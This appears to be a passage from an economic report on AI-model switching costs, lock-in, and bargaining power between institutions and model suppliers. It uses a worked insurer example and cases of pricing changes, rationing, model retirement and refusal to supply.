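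Switching models may cost less than switching the products around them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists switching costs among the features of the markets for chips, cloud services and applications, but not of the market for models, where developers stay among the best combinations of price and quality for only a few months. Klotz argues that companies are less tied to a model than to a business application, such as an accounting or personnel system, because several developers offer comparable models and a company that writes its own software with AI keeps its code when it changes models. When a company uses a business application, its data formats, workflows and staff training all fit one vendor's product.

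Klotz's argument is strongest when what the model produces can still be used without the model. An insurer that uses AI to write a claims program can keep running the program if the supply stops, but one that has a model read every claim is left with nothing to run. If the second insurer has also built instructions, memory and approvals around that model, its position is much closer to that of an application's customer.

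### How far open-weight models can replace closed ones

An institution that wants a replacement no developer can withdraw needs an open-weight model. The best of these are about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so an institution that cannot use Chinese models faces a gap of about six months. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

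The gap can be wider for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may have tuned their open-weight models to the public questions, deliberately or not. An institution's own cases are also private, so the larger figure may better indicate how an open-weight model will do on them.

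A model several months behind may still be good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers seem to have noticed, since eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, a large change from the previous December (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

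Mozilla found a smaller discount for the best open-weight models, which sold for 40% to 70% less than closed models that scored two or three points higher. The 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues found was an average across models of all abilities, so the two figures alone don't show that the discount has shrunk.

Running open models is also harder than downloading them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often complained about the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), and 17% complained about the models' performance. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so its evidence of these difficulties is more persuasive.

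An institution can avoid most of this work by paying a company to host the model, but the same model can behave differently at different hosts. Li and colleagues studied these differences using data from late 2025. Some hosts accept less text at a time, so a long claim file that one host accepts may be too long for another. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of the total at some hosts and close to 5% at others. Hosts may also alter the model's answers by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, or by adding their own filters and instructions.

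Hosts also differ in how they report errors. When a request failed, some reported success but returned an empty answer, which a claims program might take to mean that the model had found no problems. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service supplied the data, and that company gains when customers spread requests over many hosts. But differences between hosts also appear in Demirer and colleagues' data from OpenRouter, where some hosts ran the same model at over five times the speed of the slowest. Neither study measured whether hosts gave equally good answers, so an institution has to test the model at the host it intends to use.

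### How to run a trial migration

An institution can replace much of the guesswork by moving one function as a trial:

1. Choose a function that matters but where mistakes do no lasting harm. Write down the accuracy, speed and cost that the new model has to achieve before anyone sees its results.
2. Collect past cases with known correct outcomes, including rare and difficult ones. Keep half of them away from the engineers who will adapt the system.
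3. Run the new model with the old instructions and tools. If it does much worse than the old model, the system probably depends on the old model's habits.
4. Give the engineers a fixed period, such as four weeks, to adapt the system. Record their hours and all bills under the part of the switching cost that caused them, then test the result on the cases they have not seen.
5. Run the new model on live work without acting on its answers. Have staff judge the cases where it disagrees with the old one, without knowing which model gave which answer.
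6. Give the new model a small share of the live work, such as 5%, and then practise moving that work back.

Keeping some test cases hidden from engineers matters because they can adjust instructions until a model passes the cases they can see, without making it better at others. The number of cases matters too. If a model makes no serious errors in a random sample, the institution can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 3 divided by the number of cases. If it makes none in 3,000 claims, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean eight serious errors a day for an insurer whose AI handles 8,000 claims daily.

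Multiplying the cost of the trial by the number of functions would overstate the total, because the institution pays for some things only once:

total cost = costs paid once + (cost per function × number of functions)

Suppose a trial costs $1 million, of which $600,000 went on security approval, contracts and shared software. Moving ten similar functions would cost $4.6 million rather than $10 million, because the $600,000 is spent only once. Harder functions will cost more than the trial did, and a trial on customer chat is little help in estimating how long a regulator would take to approve a new way of settling claims.

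### The cost for the insurer

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants to move its claims handling from developer A's model to a rival's. It plans to take a year, and both systems will run side by side for 100 working days. All the figures are invented:

| Part of the move | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-engineering | 40 engineers for a year at $200,000 each | $8 million |
| Testing | Staff review 100,000 decisions at $60 each | $6 million |
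| Regulatory approval | 25 compliance staff for a year at $200,000 each, and $5 million for auditors and lawyers | $10 million |
| Training | 2,000 employees at $2,000 each | $4 million |
| Parallel running and lost output | The new model processes 800,000 claims at $5 each, and contractors handle 200,000 claims that it cannot yet settle at $40 each | $12 million |
| **Total** | | **$40 million** |

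Re-engineering is only a fifth of the total, so a manager who budgets from the engineers' time estimate alone will miss the other $32 million. Some executives in Zapier's survey may have made this mistake.

The $12 million is probably the most uncertain figure, because it depends on how quickly the new model reaches the required standard. If the two systems had to run together for 200 days, with the same number of claims going to contractors each day, the total would rise to $52 million. The insurer should therefore work with a range and use the trial to narrow the estimates for the largest items first.

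Staying with developer A may also cost money, because developers retire old models, and a new version from the same developer still needs testing and some training. If the insurer would have to spend $7 million moving to A's next model anyway, leaving A costs only $33 million more than staying. That difference is the amount to use when estimating how far switching costs let a supplier raise its price.

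The estimate also assumes an orderly move, with A's model available throughout. An institution that has to leave because of a dispute or an order, as the Pentagon did with Claude, may lose access before the move is finished. If A withdrew its model without notice, the insurer would have no old system to run beside the new one. The inventory allowed 60 days to set up an emergency alternative, much less than a year. The insurer would have to postpone some testing and training, and it would lose money on late claims on top of the cost of the move.

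## How to work out who has the stronger hand

Leaving developer A would cost the insurer $40 million. How much more A can charge because of this depends partly on what A would lose if the insurer left.

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this comparison. He defined one party's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it could overcome, and equated that power with the other's dependence on it. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants something the other controls, and falls as that thing becomes easier or cheaper to get elsewhere. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so calling a company powerful means little without saying over whom. Anthropic may be the stronger party in its dealings with an insurer and the weaker one in its dealings with Amazon, which rents it computing power. A supplier may also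 have power it has never used.

Emerson listed four changes that make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the other controls, find other sources of it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining with other weaker parties. The insurer could stop using AI where it adds little, keep a second model ready, become a customer whose name helps A win others, or buy jointly with other insurers. Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, which only makes a demand easier for the weaker party to bear. For example, an insurer that cuts other budgets to absorb a price rise is just as exposed to the next one.

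### A formula for the price

Emerson's theory gives directions but no amounts. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where each side's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have had without a deal. If the deal is a price, and one side may get more than half of the joint gain, the result is:

p = c + d_s + β[(V − c) − d_b − d_s]

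- p is the price.
- V is what the AI labour is worth to the buyer, before paying for it.
- c is what it costs the supplier to provide.
- d_b is what the buyer gets without a deal.
- d_s is what the supplier gets without a deal.
- β is the supplier's share of the joint gain, from 0 to 1.

The square bracket contains the joint gain, which is the value the deal creates minus what the two sides could get without it. If the gain is negative, they have no reason to deal.

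Suppose that A's model is worth $100 million a year to the insurer and costs A $20 million to provide. A rival's service is worth 90 at a price of 30, so the insurer would gain 60 from it, less the cost of switching. A has spare capacity that would earn nothing without the insurer, and the two sides split the gain equally. In millions of dollars for one year, the prices are:

- with no switching cost: 20 + ½(80 − 60) = 30
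- with a switching cost of 40: 20 + ½(80 − 20) = 50

The switching cost raises the price by only half its amount because the two sides equally split the saving from avoiding a move. If computing is scarce and A could earn 25 by serving someone else, the price becomes 20 + 25 + ½(80 − 20 − 25) = 62.5, more than double the original 30, for the same model doing the same work. Without the switching cost, the bracket would be −5 and there would be no deal. The insurer would use the rival, and A would sell its capacity elsewhere.

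The insurer can estimate V and d_b from its own accounts and a trial migration, but it has to guess A's costs. An error in that guess changes the estimated price by only half as much. If c were 10 instead of 20, the price with the switching cost would be 45 instead of 50.

Two adjustments matter more. The first is to use the net cost of leaving A, which is 33 after allowing for the move to A's next model and gives a price of 46.5. The second is to account for the length of the contract, because the insurer pays to switch only once. In a four-year contract on otherwise unchanged terms, a switching cost of 40 still adds 20 in total, or 5 a year.

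### What happens while the two sides disagree

The calculation assumes that if the talks fail, the insurer leaves for good. But failed talks often lead to another round, and the work may stop in the meantime. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two pressures to settle, impatience and the risk that negotiations will break down. The choice of d_b and d_s depends on which pressure applies.

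If the pressure comes from delay, d_b and d_s are what each side earns during the dispute. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that an outside option then matters only if it is worth more than its holder would get from the bargain, because a threat to leave for something worse is not believable. If the option is better, the other side has to match it, so its holder receives at least what the option is worth.

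Suppose that neither A nor the insurer earns anything during a dispute. They would split the 80 equally, at a price of 60. With no switching cost, however, the insurer could get 60 from the rival, so A has to match that and can charge only 40. With a switching cost of 40, the insurer could get only 20 from the rival. That is less than the 40 it gets from A under the equal split, so the split holds and the price is 60.

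The table compares this "stoppage model" with the "exit model" used earlier, in which failed talks end the relationship.

| Switching cost | Price in the exit model | Price in the stoppage model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

A switching cost of 40 adds 20 to the price in both models, but only by coincidence. In the exit model, each dollar of switching cost adds 50 cents to the price. In the stoppage model, each dollar adds a dollar until the switching cost reaches 20, and nothing after that. An insurer that cut its switching cost from 40 to 25 would therefore save 7.5 a year in the exit model and nothing in the stoppage model.

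Fallback capacity helps more if the danger is a stoppage. If the insurer's staff could process enough claims during a dispute to earn it 30 a year, the price would fall from 60 to 45. If the insurer instead lost 20 a year because it had to pay for late decisions, the price would rise to 70. The inventory of dependence is thus the main source of figures for the stoppage model, and the estimate of switching cost is the main source for the exit model.

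*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) provides some evidence for treating outside options as a floor. In the experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional method of using outside options as d_b and d_s. But the theory assumes that a party always hears one more offer before it walks out. If a party can make a final offer and leave, several outcomes become possible. An institution that doesn't know how a dispute would go can calculate both prices and treat them as a range, here 50 to 60.

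The supplier's share, β, can also differ from a half. If delay is the only pressure, β equals the buyer's discount rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. A discount rate measures how much less a party values money for each year it has to wait. An insurer that discounts at 10% a year, facing a supplier that discounts at 5%, would concede two-thirds of the gain. In the stoppage model, this would raise the price from 60 to about 73. If the risk of a breakdown matters much more than delay, the shares approach equality.

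### Why the price can rise after signing

Before the insurer fitted its claims process to A's model, it could have gained 60 by choosing the rival, but afterwards it would gain only 20. It is hold-up if A uses this change to raise the price from 30 to 50. If A could make a single final offer and take the whole joint gain (β = 1), the price would rise from 40 to 80, an increase equal to the insurer's full switching cost.

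Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to show that the supplier can also be exploited. A publisher rents the press, with its operator, for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500, so once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can plead poor business and push the price down by almost $2,000. But if the publisher cannot quickly find another press, the owner can push the price up by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs. A developer that built a special version of its model for one ministry would be as exposed as the press owner. An institution whose supplier says it is short of computing power is more like the publisher, because it can seldom check the claim.

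Klein and his co-authors stressed that hold-up can occur without a monopoly. Even if many suppliers compete before the investment, the buyer may have only one practical choice after it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI, where tools built around one model create "localized single-provider dependence" in a market with many providers. Klotz expects sellers of business applications to strengthen their own hold on customers by adding AI features that customers would lose if they left.

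An enforceable contract gives only partial protection. A newspaper that loses its press tonight cannot wait for a court, so an illegal threat to remove the press may still work. Fear of such threats leads buyers to keep standby equipment they would not otherwise need, or to avoid investments that would tie them to one supplier, so hold-up can be costly even if it never happens. Newspapers generally owned their presses for this reason. Book publishers generally did not, because a book could wait and presses anywhere in the country could print it.

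Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) argued that ownership matters because no contract can cover every situation. The owner of an asset decides what to do with it in the cases the contract leaves out, which strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining and gives the owner more reason to invest. A developer that controls a closed model can retire a version or tighten a filter unless the contract prevents it. An insurer that owns its agent software and test cases keeps more of the return on its investment in them. But a developer that gave up control of its model would have less reason to improve it.

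### Low prices first, high prices later

Suppliers can foresee lock-in too, and may compete for customers who will be worth more later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe the simplest case, in which two identical suppliers sell to one buyer over two periods and cannot commit to future prices. In the second period the chosen supplier charges its cost plus the switching cost, because the rival cannot beat that price. To win the buyer in the first period, each supplier is willing to charge its cost *minus* the switching cost. Over the two periods the buyer pays exactly the supplier's costs, even if it did not foresee the price rise.

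If both suppliers could serve the insurer for $20 million a year and switching cost $40 million, the second-year price would be $60 million. The first-year price would be −$20 million, so the winning supplier would pay the insurer to sign. The two-year total of $40 million would be the same as if switching were free. This is a serious objection to complaints about hold-up, because the buyer may already have received the supplier's later gain as an early discount.

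But a supplier that pays customers to sign will attract some who take the money and never buy again. If suppliers will not charge less than zero, the insurer pays 60 over the two years, 20 more than the service costs to provide. Suppliers could return that 20 to the buyer as free engineering work, or they could spend it on advertising, which does nothing for the buyer. Even when the total is fair, customers buy too much at the low first price and too little at the high second price.

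Competition before signing also cannot make a supplier pass on to the buyer a later gain that nobody foresaw. An institution that starts with a few user licences and gradually moves 80% of its claims to one model has never asked suppliers to bid for all of that work.

A supplier that has to charge everyone the same price cannot fully exploit its existing customers without putting off new ones. This partly protects institutions that buy AI labour at published prices. Large customers that negotiate individually lack this protection, though they may get discounts. Farrell and Klemperer judged that, on balance, switching costs probably raise prices.

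Prices for AI labour have nevertheless fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million prompt tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 by early 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model at least as good, and identifies competition as the main cause of the faster decline since May 2024. This is good evidence against any general power to raise prices, but lock-in can persist while prices fall. If A's cost and the rival's price each dropped by 10, the insurer would pay 40 instead of 50. It would pay 20 without a switching cost, so lock-in would still cost it 20.

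### Lock-in and quality

A supplier can also exploit a locked-in customer by letting quality slip, and quality is harder to write into a contract than price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) models a version of this problem. In the model, the supplier first chooses how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring costs money, and it pays only if evidence of harm lets the buyer recover part of its loss.

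Burnat and Davidson assume that switching costs reduce the fraction the buyer can recover from δ, its value without lock-in, to δ/(1 + s), where s is an index of switching cost. A buyer at s = 9 therefore recovers a tenth of what a buyer with no switching cost would, and monitors less. Less monitoring produces less evidence for regulators, so the supplier faces fewer penalties and spends less on prevention. The supplier still meets the buyer's inspection requirements exactly, so the records look the same.

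In the worked example, there is a 60% chance of harm if the supplier does nothing. The chance is 37% at s = 9 and 27% at s = 1. Adding strong independent audits at s = 1 reduces it to zero, and audits that strong would work at any level of lock-in.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that lock-in weakens the buyer's recourse. The model has one supplier and one round, so neither competition nor reputation can restrain the supplier. The switching cost is fixed and the two sides do not bargain over price, so the model cannot be used to work out whether a discount compensates the buyer. It also leaves out a common reason to monitor. An insurer that finds a wrongly rejected claim can correct it without A's help, and it may check more carefully if it can't leave. The paper provides no data on whether deeply integrated customers really monitor less.

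### When an input can command a high price

Lock-in explains how one supplier can charge more than its rivals. But a shortage or a rise in costs could affect all suppliers of AI labour at once, and then it matters how badly buyers need AI labour of any kind. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall used the example of a plasterers' strike to give four conditions under which a cut in the supply of one input to a product would raise that input's price a great deal.

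The first condition is that the input has no good substitute at a moderate price. AI labour fits this best over days or weeks, because over a year or two an insurer can retrain people or run an open-weight model. Marshall added that buyers can change the product, as a homeowner can make do with less plaster. Similarly, an insurer could pay small claims without examining them and accept some fraud.

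Marshall's second condition is that customers keep buying the final product when its price rises. Drivers who must have insurance will not give it up over a small increase, but they may choose another insurer. If A raises its price for only one insurer, that insurer will struggle to pass the cost on. If all suppliers raise their prices for all insurers, drivers will probably pay much of the increase.

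The third condition is that the input makes up a small share of total costs. If plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, a 50% rise in those wages hardly affects house prices. Doubling the AI bill would have little effect on the total costs of the median firm in Ramp's data, but a large effect on those of the top 1%, whose AI bill per employee is as large as many salaries. If the insurer's total expenses were $2 billion a year, a rise in its AI bill from $30 million to $50 million would increase them by 1%.

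The economist John Hicks later corrected this condition. As Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains, a small share helps the seller only if demand for the final product responds more to price than the buyer's choice of inputs does. In the simplest case, where other inputs are available at constant prices:

response of demand for the input = kη + (1 − k)σ

Here k is the input's share of costs, η is the percentage fall in sales of the product when its price rises by 1%, and σ measures how readily the buyer replaces the input with others. Suppose replacement is hard (σ = 0.2) and customers are price-sensitive (η = 1.5). A 1% rise in the input's price then cuts demand for it by 0.33% if it makes up 10% of costs and by 0.85% if it makes up 50%, so a small share helps the seller. If replacement is easy (σ = 2) and customers are less price-sensitive (η = 0.5), demand falls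 by 1.85% and 1.25% respectively, so a small share hurts the seller. A low AI bill therefore does not protect an institution that cannot replace the work, nor does it help a supplier whose model is easy to replace.

Marshall's last condition is about the other inputs. If bricklayers have nowhere else to work, they accept lower pay when building slows, which leaves more money for the plasterers. In modern versions, such as UC Davis' *4A. Hicks Marshall Laws of Derived Demand*, demand for an input is less sensitive to its price when the supply of other inputs cannot easily expand. This applies to AI labour in a shortage. If many insurers tried to hire claims handlers in the same month, wages would rise, and insurers that tried to run their own models would compete for the same scarce processors.

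Evidence on how buyers respond to AI prices is limited. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes by a smaller percentage than price. It also finds heavy use of expensive models, which suggests that customers will pay for quality. Demirer and colleagues estimated that use changes by a slightly larger percentage than price. Both results come from OpenRouter, so demand from an insurer whose claims process is built around a model is probably less sensitive. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that demand will be least sensitive in uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial robots, and that prices will swing more as such uses grow, but it does not estimate either effect.

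### The supplier's dependence on its buyers

The supplier's size does not appear in the formula. At a price of 50, losing the insurer would cost A 30, whether A had ten customers or ten thousand. Size matters indirectly, because a large supplier can wait longer for a deal, which raises β. Losing one average customer would barely affect Anthropic, for example. A small operator with the same 30 at stake and $60 million of fixed bills might have to settle quickly. The insurer would still be unwise to press the operator too hard, because its own claims processing would stop if the operator failed.

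A supplier's reliance on a few customers also matters when they are hard to replace. If new customers are waiting, the supplier can sell them the same computing, so d_s is high. If not, the supplier's fixed costs weaken its position. Suppose A has already committed to pay for machines that would stand idle without the insurer, so that serving the insurer adds only 5 to A's costs. The price at a switching cost of 40 then falls from 50 to 42.5. Anthropic's computing commitments could therefore strengthen its customers' position if demand slowed, although a shortage like the one in the spring of 2026 would strengthen Anthropic's.

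Training is a fixed cost too. *AI Token Futures Market* divides the cost of a token into the expense of running the model and a share of the expense of training it. Suppose the insurer's share of training would be 15 a year. At a price of 30, A covers its running costs of 20 and has 10 left towards the 15. It still gains by signing, because it has already spent the training money, but if every customer paid on those terms, A could not afford to train another model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) concludes that if nothing made switching difficult, providers would compete away all their gains and leave the market. That conclusion is too strong where models differ in quality, but some of what buyers pay because of lock-in may finance models that they want, though nothing ensures that the amount is right.

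Reputation can restrain a supplier even when a single customer cannot. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. If news of a harsh renewal drove away customers worth 0.1% of that, the company would lose $35 million in sales, which could outweigh the $20 million gained from one locked-in insurer. Klein and his co-authors saw the fear of losing future business as a major reason firms keep promises that no court would enforce. Reputation is a weaker restraint if other customers never hear about the renewal, or can't tell hold-up from a genuine rise in costs.

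Rivals restrain a supplier most when the supplier is competing for new customers. Farrell and Klemperer note that switching costs discourage sellers from pursuing each other's existing customers. Still, a rival that expects to keep the insurer for years may offer to pay part of the cost of the move. If it offered to pay 15 of the 40, switching would be worth 35 to the insurer, and A's price in the exit model would fall from 50 to 42.5 even if the insurer stayed with A.

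## How suppliers can use their position, and how to recognise it

A developer that wants more from the insurer can raise the price, but it can also supply less, change the terms of use, alter the model, retire it or refuse to supply it. Developers also do these things when they run short of computing capacity, when their costs rise, or when a safety problem or a government order leaves them little choice. A customer who can't tell the difference may try to negotiate over a shortage that negotiation can't end, or give in to a demand it could have resisted.

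### A test for leverage

A supplier uses *leverage* when it gets something from a customer by making the supply worse or threatening to. Four questions help to tell leverage from other causes:

1. What did the supplier ask for? Leverage needs a demand that the customer can meet. If the customer can do nothing to restore the supply, the supplier isn't bargaining, although it may be trying to weaken a competitor.
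2. Who gained? A supplier that loses money by the change probably has another reason for it, unless the change hurts a rival more.
3. Did the supplier treat its rivals like its other customers? A rise in costs is no reason to single out customers who compete with the supplier.
4. How much notice did it give? With a year's notice, the insurer could make its planned $40 million move. With none, it would have to negotiate while claims piled up.

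No single answer is decisive. For example, emergencies leave no time for notice, and a supplier with a genuine shortage still has to choose whom to cut.

### Price

A supplier can raise a customer's bill by changing the unit it charges for. With a fixed fee per seat, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use, while billing by the token passes that cost to the customer. Suppose the insurer pays $40 a month for each of 1,000 programmers. If 900 of them use $20 worth of tokens and the other 100, who run agents all day, use $500 worth, token billing raises the monthly bill from $40,000 to $68,000.

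GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, switched its Copilot assistant from billing by the request to billing by use at the start of June 2026. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some users used up a month's allowance in less than a day. GitHub had announced the change in April and applied it to subscribers generally, and customers could reduce their bills by using less. Cost is a good explanation for the change, because an agent working for an hour uses far more computing than a quick question. Lock-in may still have made the change easier, since some programmers had already arranged their work around cheap agents.

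Many employers responded to higher AI bills by using less AI. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* drew on leaks from Citi, Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and other companies. It described managers pleading with staff to choose less powerful models, and some companies switching off certain models. At least one company's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. An employer can withdraw an expensive model from staff who use it to draft emails, but not one that settles most of its claims.

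Anthropic's treatment of large customers looks more like leverage. These customers commit to spending a certain amount in return for a discount, typically around 15%. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information, Anthropic ends the discount as soon as a customer has spent the committed amount, so the customer has to negotiate a new agreement or pay about 18% more per token. The evidence comes from managers at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them said Anthropic's sales teams start calling and emailing as soon as the commitment runs out.

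Suppose the insurer has committed to spending $30 million a year and spends it all in nine months. At the same rate of use, the last three months would cost $11.8 million instead of $10 million. The extra $1.8 million is far too little to justify a $40 million move, so the insurer will pay it or sign a larger commitment.

Costs don't explain this policy well, since Anthropic told a business partner that its gross margin on existing models was around 75%. Parekh points to scarce computing as one reason. But Anthropic's sales teams press customers at the cap to commit to more, which a supplier that only wanted to save computing would not do. Larger commitments would help Anthropic plan, because it buys computing years ahead. Kahn noted that Anthropic has been moving customers to multi-year deals that they cannot cancel. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue remaining.

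Customers agreed to the cap, so they had some notice, but an institution that runs agents may not be able to predict when it will reach it. OpenAI gives customers the rest of the month and the following month to negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually let the discount continue until the cloud contract ends.

In April 2026, Anthropic also stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate subscriptions, though they could still pay by use. Cost explains part of this decision, because heavy use of a flat-rate plan is expensive to serve. But Anthropic also sells its own agent, Claude Code, and the change gave it an advantage over those companies.

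### Quantity

A supplier that is short of computing can ration its customers, raise its prices or do both. Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving AI processors for a future date, CIO Dive reported. Google rationed Gemini instead, telling Meta around March 2026 that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a *Financial Times* report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. According to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026), Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and safety work, and responded by telling staff to use tokens more efficiently and moving work to its own model, Muse Spark.

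The shortage seems to have been real, although the limit looks suspicious because Google and Meta compete in advertising and AI. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that the company's researchers also had to queue for computing. Several other customers also got less than they wanted, though the effect on them was smaller. Google gave up sales, and no report mentions a demand that Meta could have met to get more capacity.

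The larger effect on Meta doesn't prove that Google singled it out. Suppose a supplier has 100 units of capacity. One customer wants 90 units and five others want 10 each. If the supplier cuts every order in proportion, each customer gets 71% of what it asked for. If it fills small orders first, the five get everything they asked for and the large customer gets 50 units, or 56% of its order. Neither rule considers whether a customer competes with the supplier, but the largest customer gets much less under the second. To show discrimination, Meta would need to know what Google gave a customer of similar size that was not a competitor.

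### Terms of use

A supplier can make a model unusable for some work by changing its terms, even if the price and quality stay the same. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required some retention of customers' data. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model the next day, according to *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 about how the large AI companies limited one another's products. Microsoft's lawyers were worried about customer data, internal code and other confidential material, and began to assess whether staff could use the model.

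Retained data can help a supplier find misuse that is visible only across many requests. The supplier could also learn a good deal about a customer's business from it, which matters most to a customer that competes with the supplier, as Microsoft does with Anthropic. But the available evidence suggests that Anthropic lost business because of the requirement. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its S-1. A supplier using leverage would normally ask for something worth more to it than the sales it loses, so safety is the more likely motive. Customers with strict duties of confidentiality had the same problem whatever the motive.

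Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, can copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts to distil Claude, holding 28.8 million exchanges with it in about six weeks. Meta restricted its staff's use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex in building models because it feared that their output would get into its training data and breach the ban.

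This term is aimed at rivals and protects developers' investment, as a patent would, but it may also weaken a customer's outside option. If the insurer wanted to train a small model on developer A's past claims decisions, its lawyers would first have to establish whether that model counted as a competitor.

SAP, which sells accounting and personnel software, provides a clearer case of leverage. According to CIO Dive, the research firm Forrester warned that new SAP rules would restrict other companies' AI agents and large-scale data extraction. SAP also made its own agent-building product free until the end of 2026. Forrester expects customers to face a "metered tollbooth" in 2027, though this charge is only a forecast. Restricting outside agents can protect security and prevent overloading, but it also benefits SAP and disadvantages its rivals, and customers can avoid the restriction by using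 methods that SAP endorses.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over terms as well, since it concerned which military uses the company would allow.

### The model's behaviour

A supplier can also change what a model does while keeping its name and price the same. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it added a stricter classifier to Fable 5. It asked customers for nothing in return and risked losing programmers whose harmless requests the classifier blocked. The change also addressed the flaw that officials had cited when they restricted the model, so safety and legal concerns explain it better than an attempt to use leverage. The change was fairly easy to see because customers received a notice each time they triggered the classifier.

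Other changes are harder to notice. A supplier that is short of computing power might let a model reason for less time, or store its parameters less precisely, and customers would see only slightly worse answers. An institution can look for this by running the same test cases every month. If the model used to get 95% of 1,000 cases right, a fall to 92% would be hard to put down to chance. A fall to 94% could be chance, and detecting it with reasonable confidence would take around 4,000 cases. Even then, the institution would know only that the model had got worse, and would have to ask the supplier why.

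### Retirement

Developers retire old models because running each one takes up machines and staff time that could go to a newer one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it withdrew the model again. Programs that used GPT-4o through the API kept working throughout.

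The restoration lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share was still hundreds of thousands of people, but OpenAI could easily do without them.

The first removal came without notice, but OpenAI made no demand and treated all ChatGPT users alike, so it looks like OpenAI was trying to simplify the product and misjudged its users. OpenAI did gain from how it reversed the decision, because free users had to subscribe to get GPT-4o back. The protest worked because many customers complained publicly at once, while the product was new and they could easily switch to rivals. An insurer that objected alone to the retirement of an API model could not count on the same result.

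Retirement does make it relatively cheaper for customers to switch suppliers. The insurer has to pay to move to A's next model anyway, so going to a rival costs only $33 million more than staying. It should therefore ask rivals for offers when A announces a retirement date, before paying to test A's new model.

### Refusal to supply

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes software for programmers, and news organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

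Later events help separate the two reasons. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Cognition, another maker of programming agents, bought the company instead. Cognition announced at the same time that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. The shortage may have eased a little in those six weeks, but the change of buyer is the obvious explanation for the restored access.

Anthropic withheld its model from Windsurf when OpenAI, a rival, was about to buy the company. Windsurf's product also competed with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Other programming tools, such as Cursor, kept their access. Economists call it *foreclosure* when a supplier denies a rival something it needs to compete. It was not hold-up, because Anthropic did not ask Windsurf for money or better terms. Anthropic also had a legitimate concern that OpenAI could have learned from Windsurf's use of Claude. Windsurf's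 customers had no part in the dispute, but they had to find another way to pay for Claude or use a different model.

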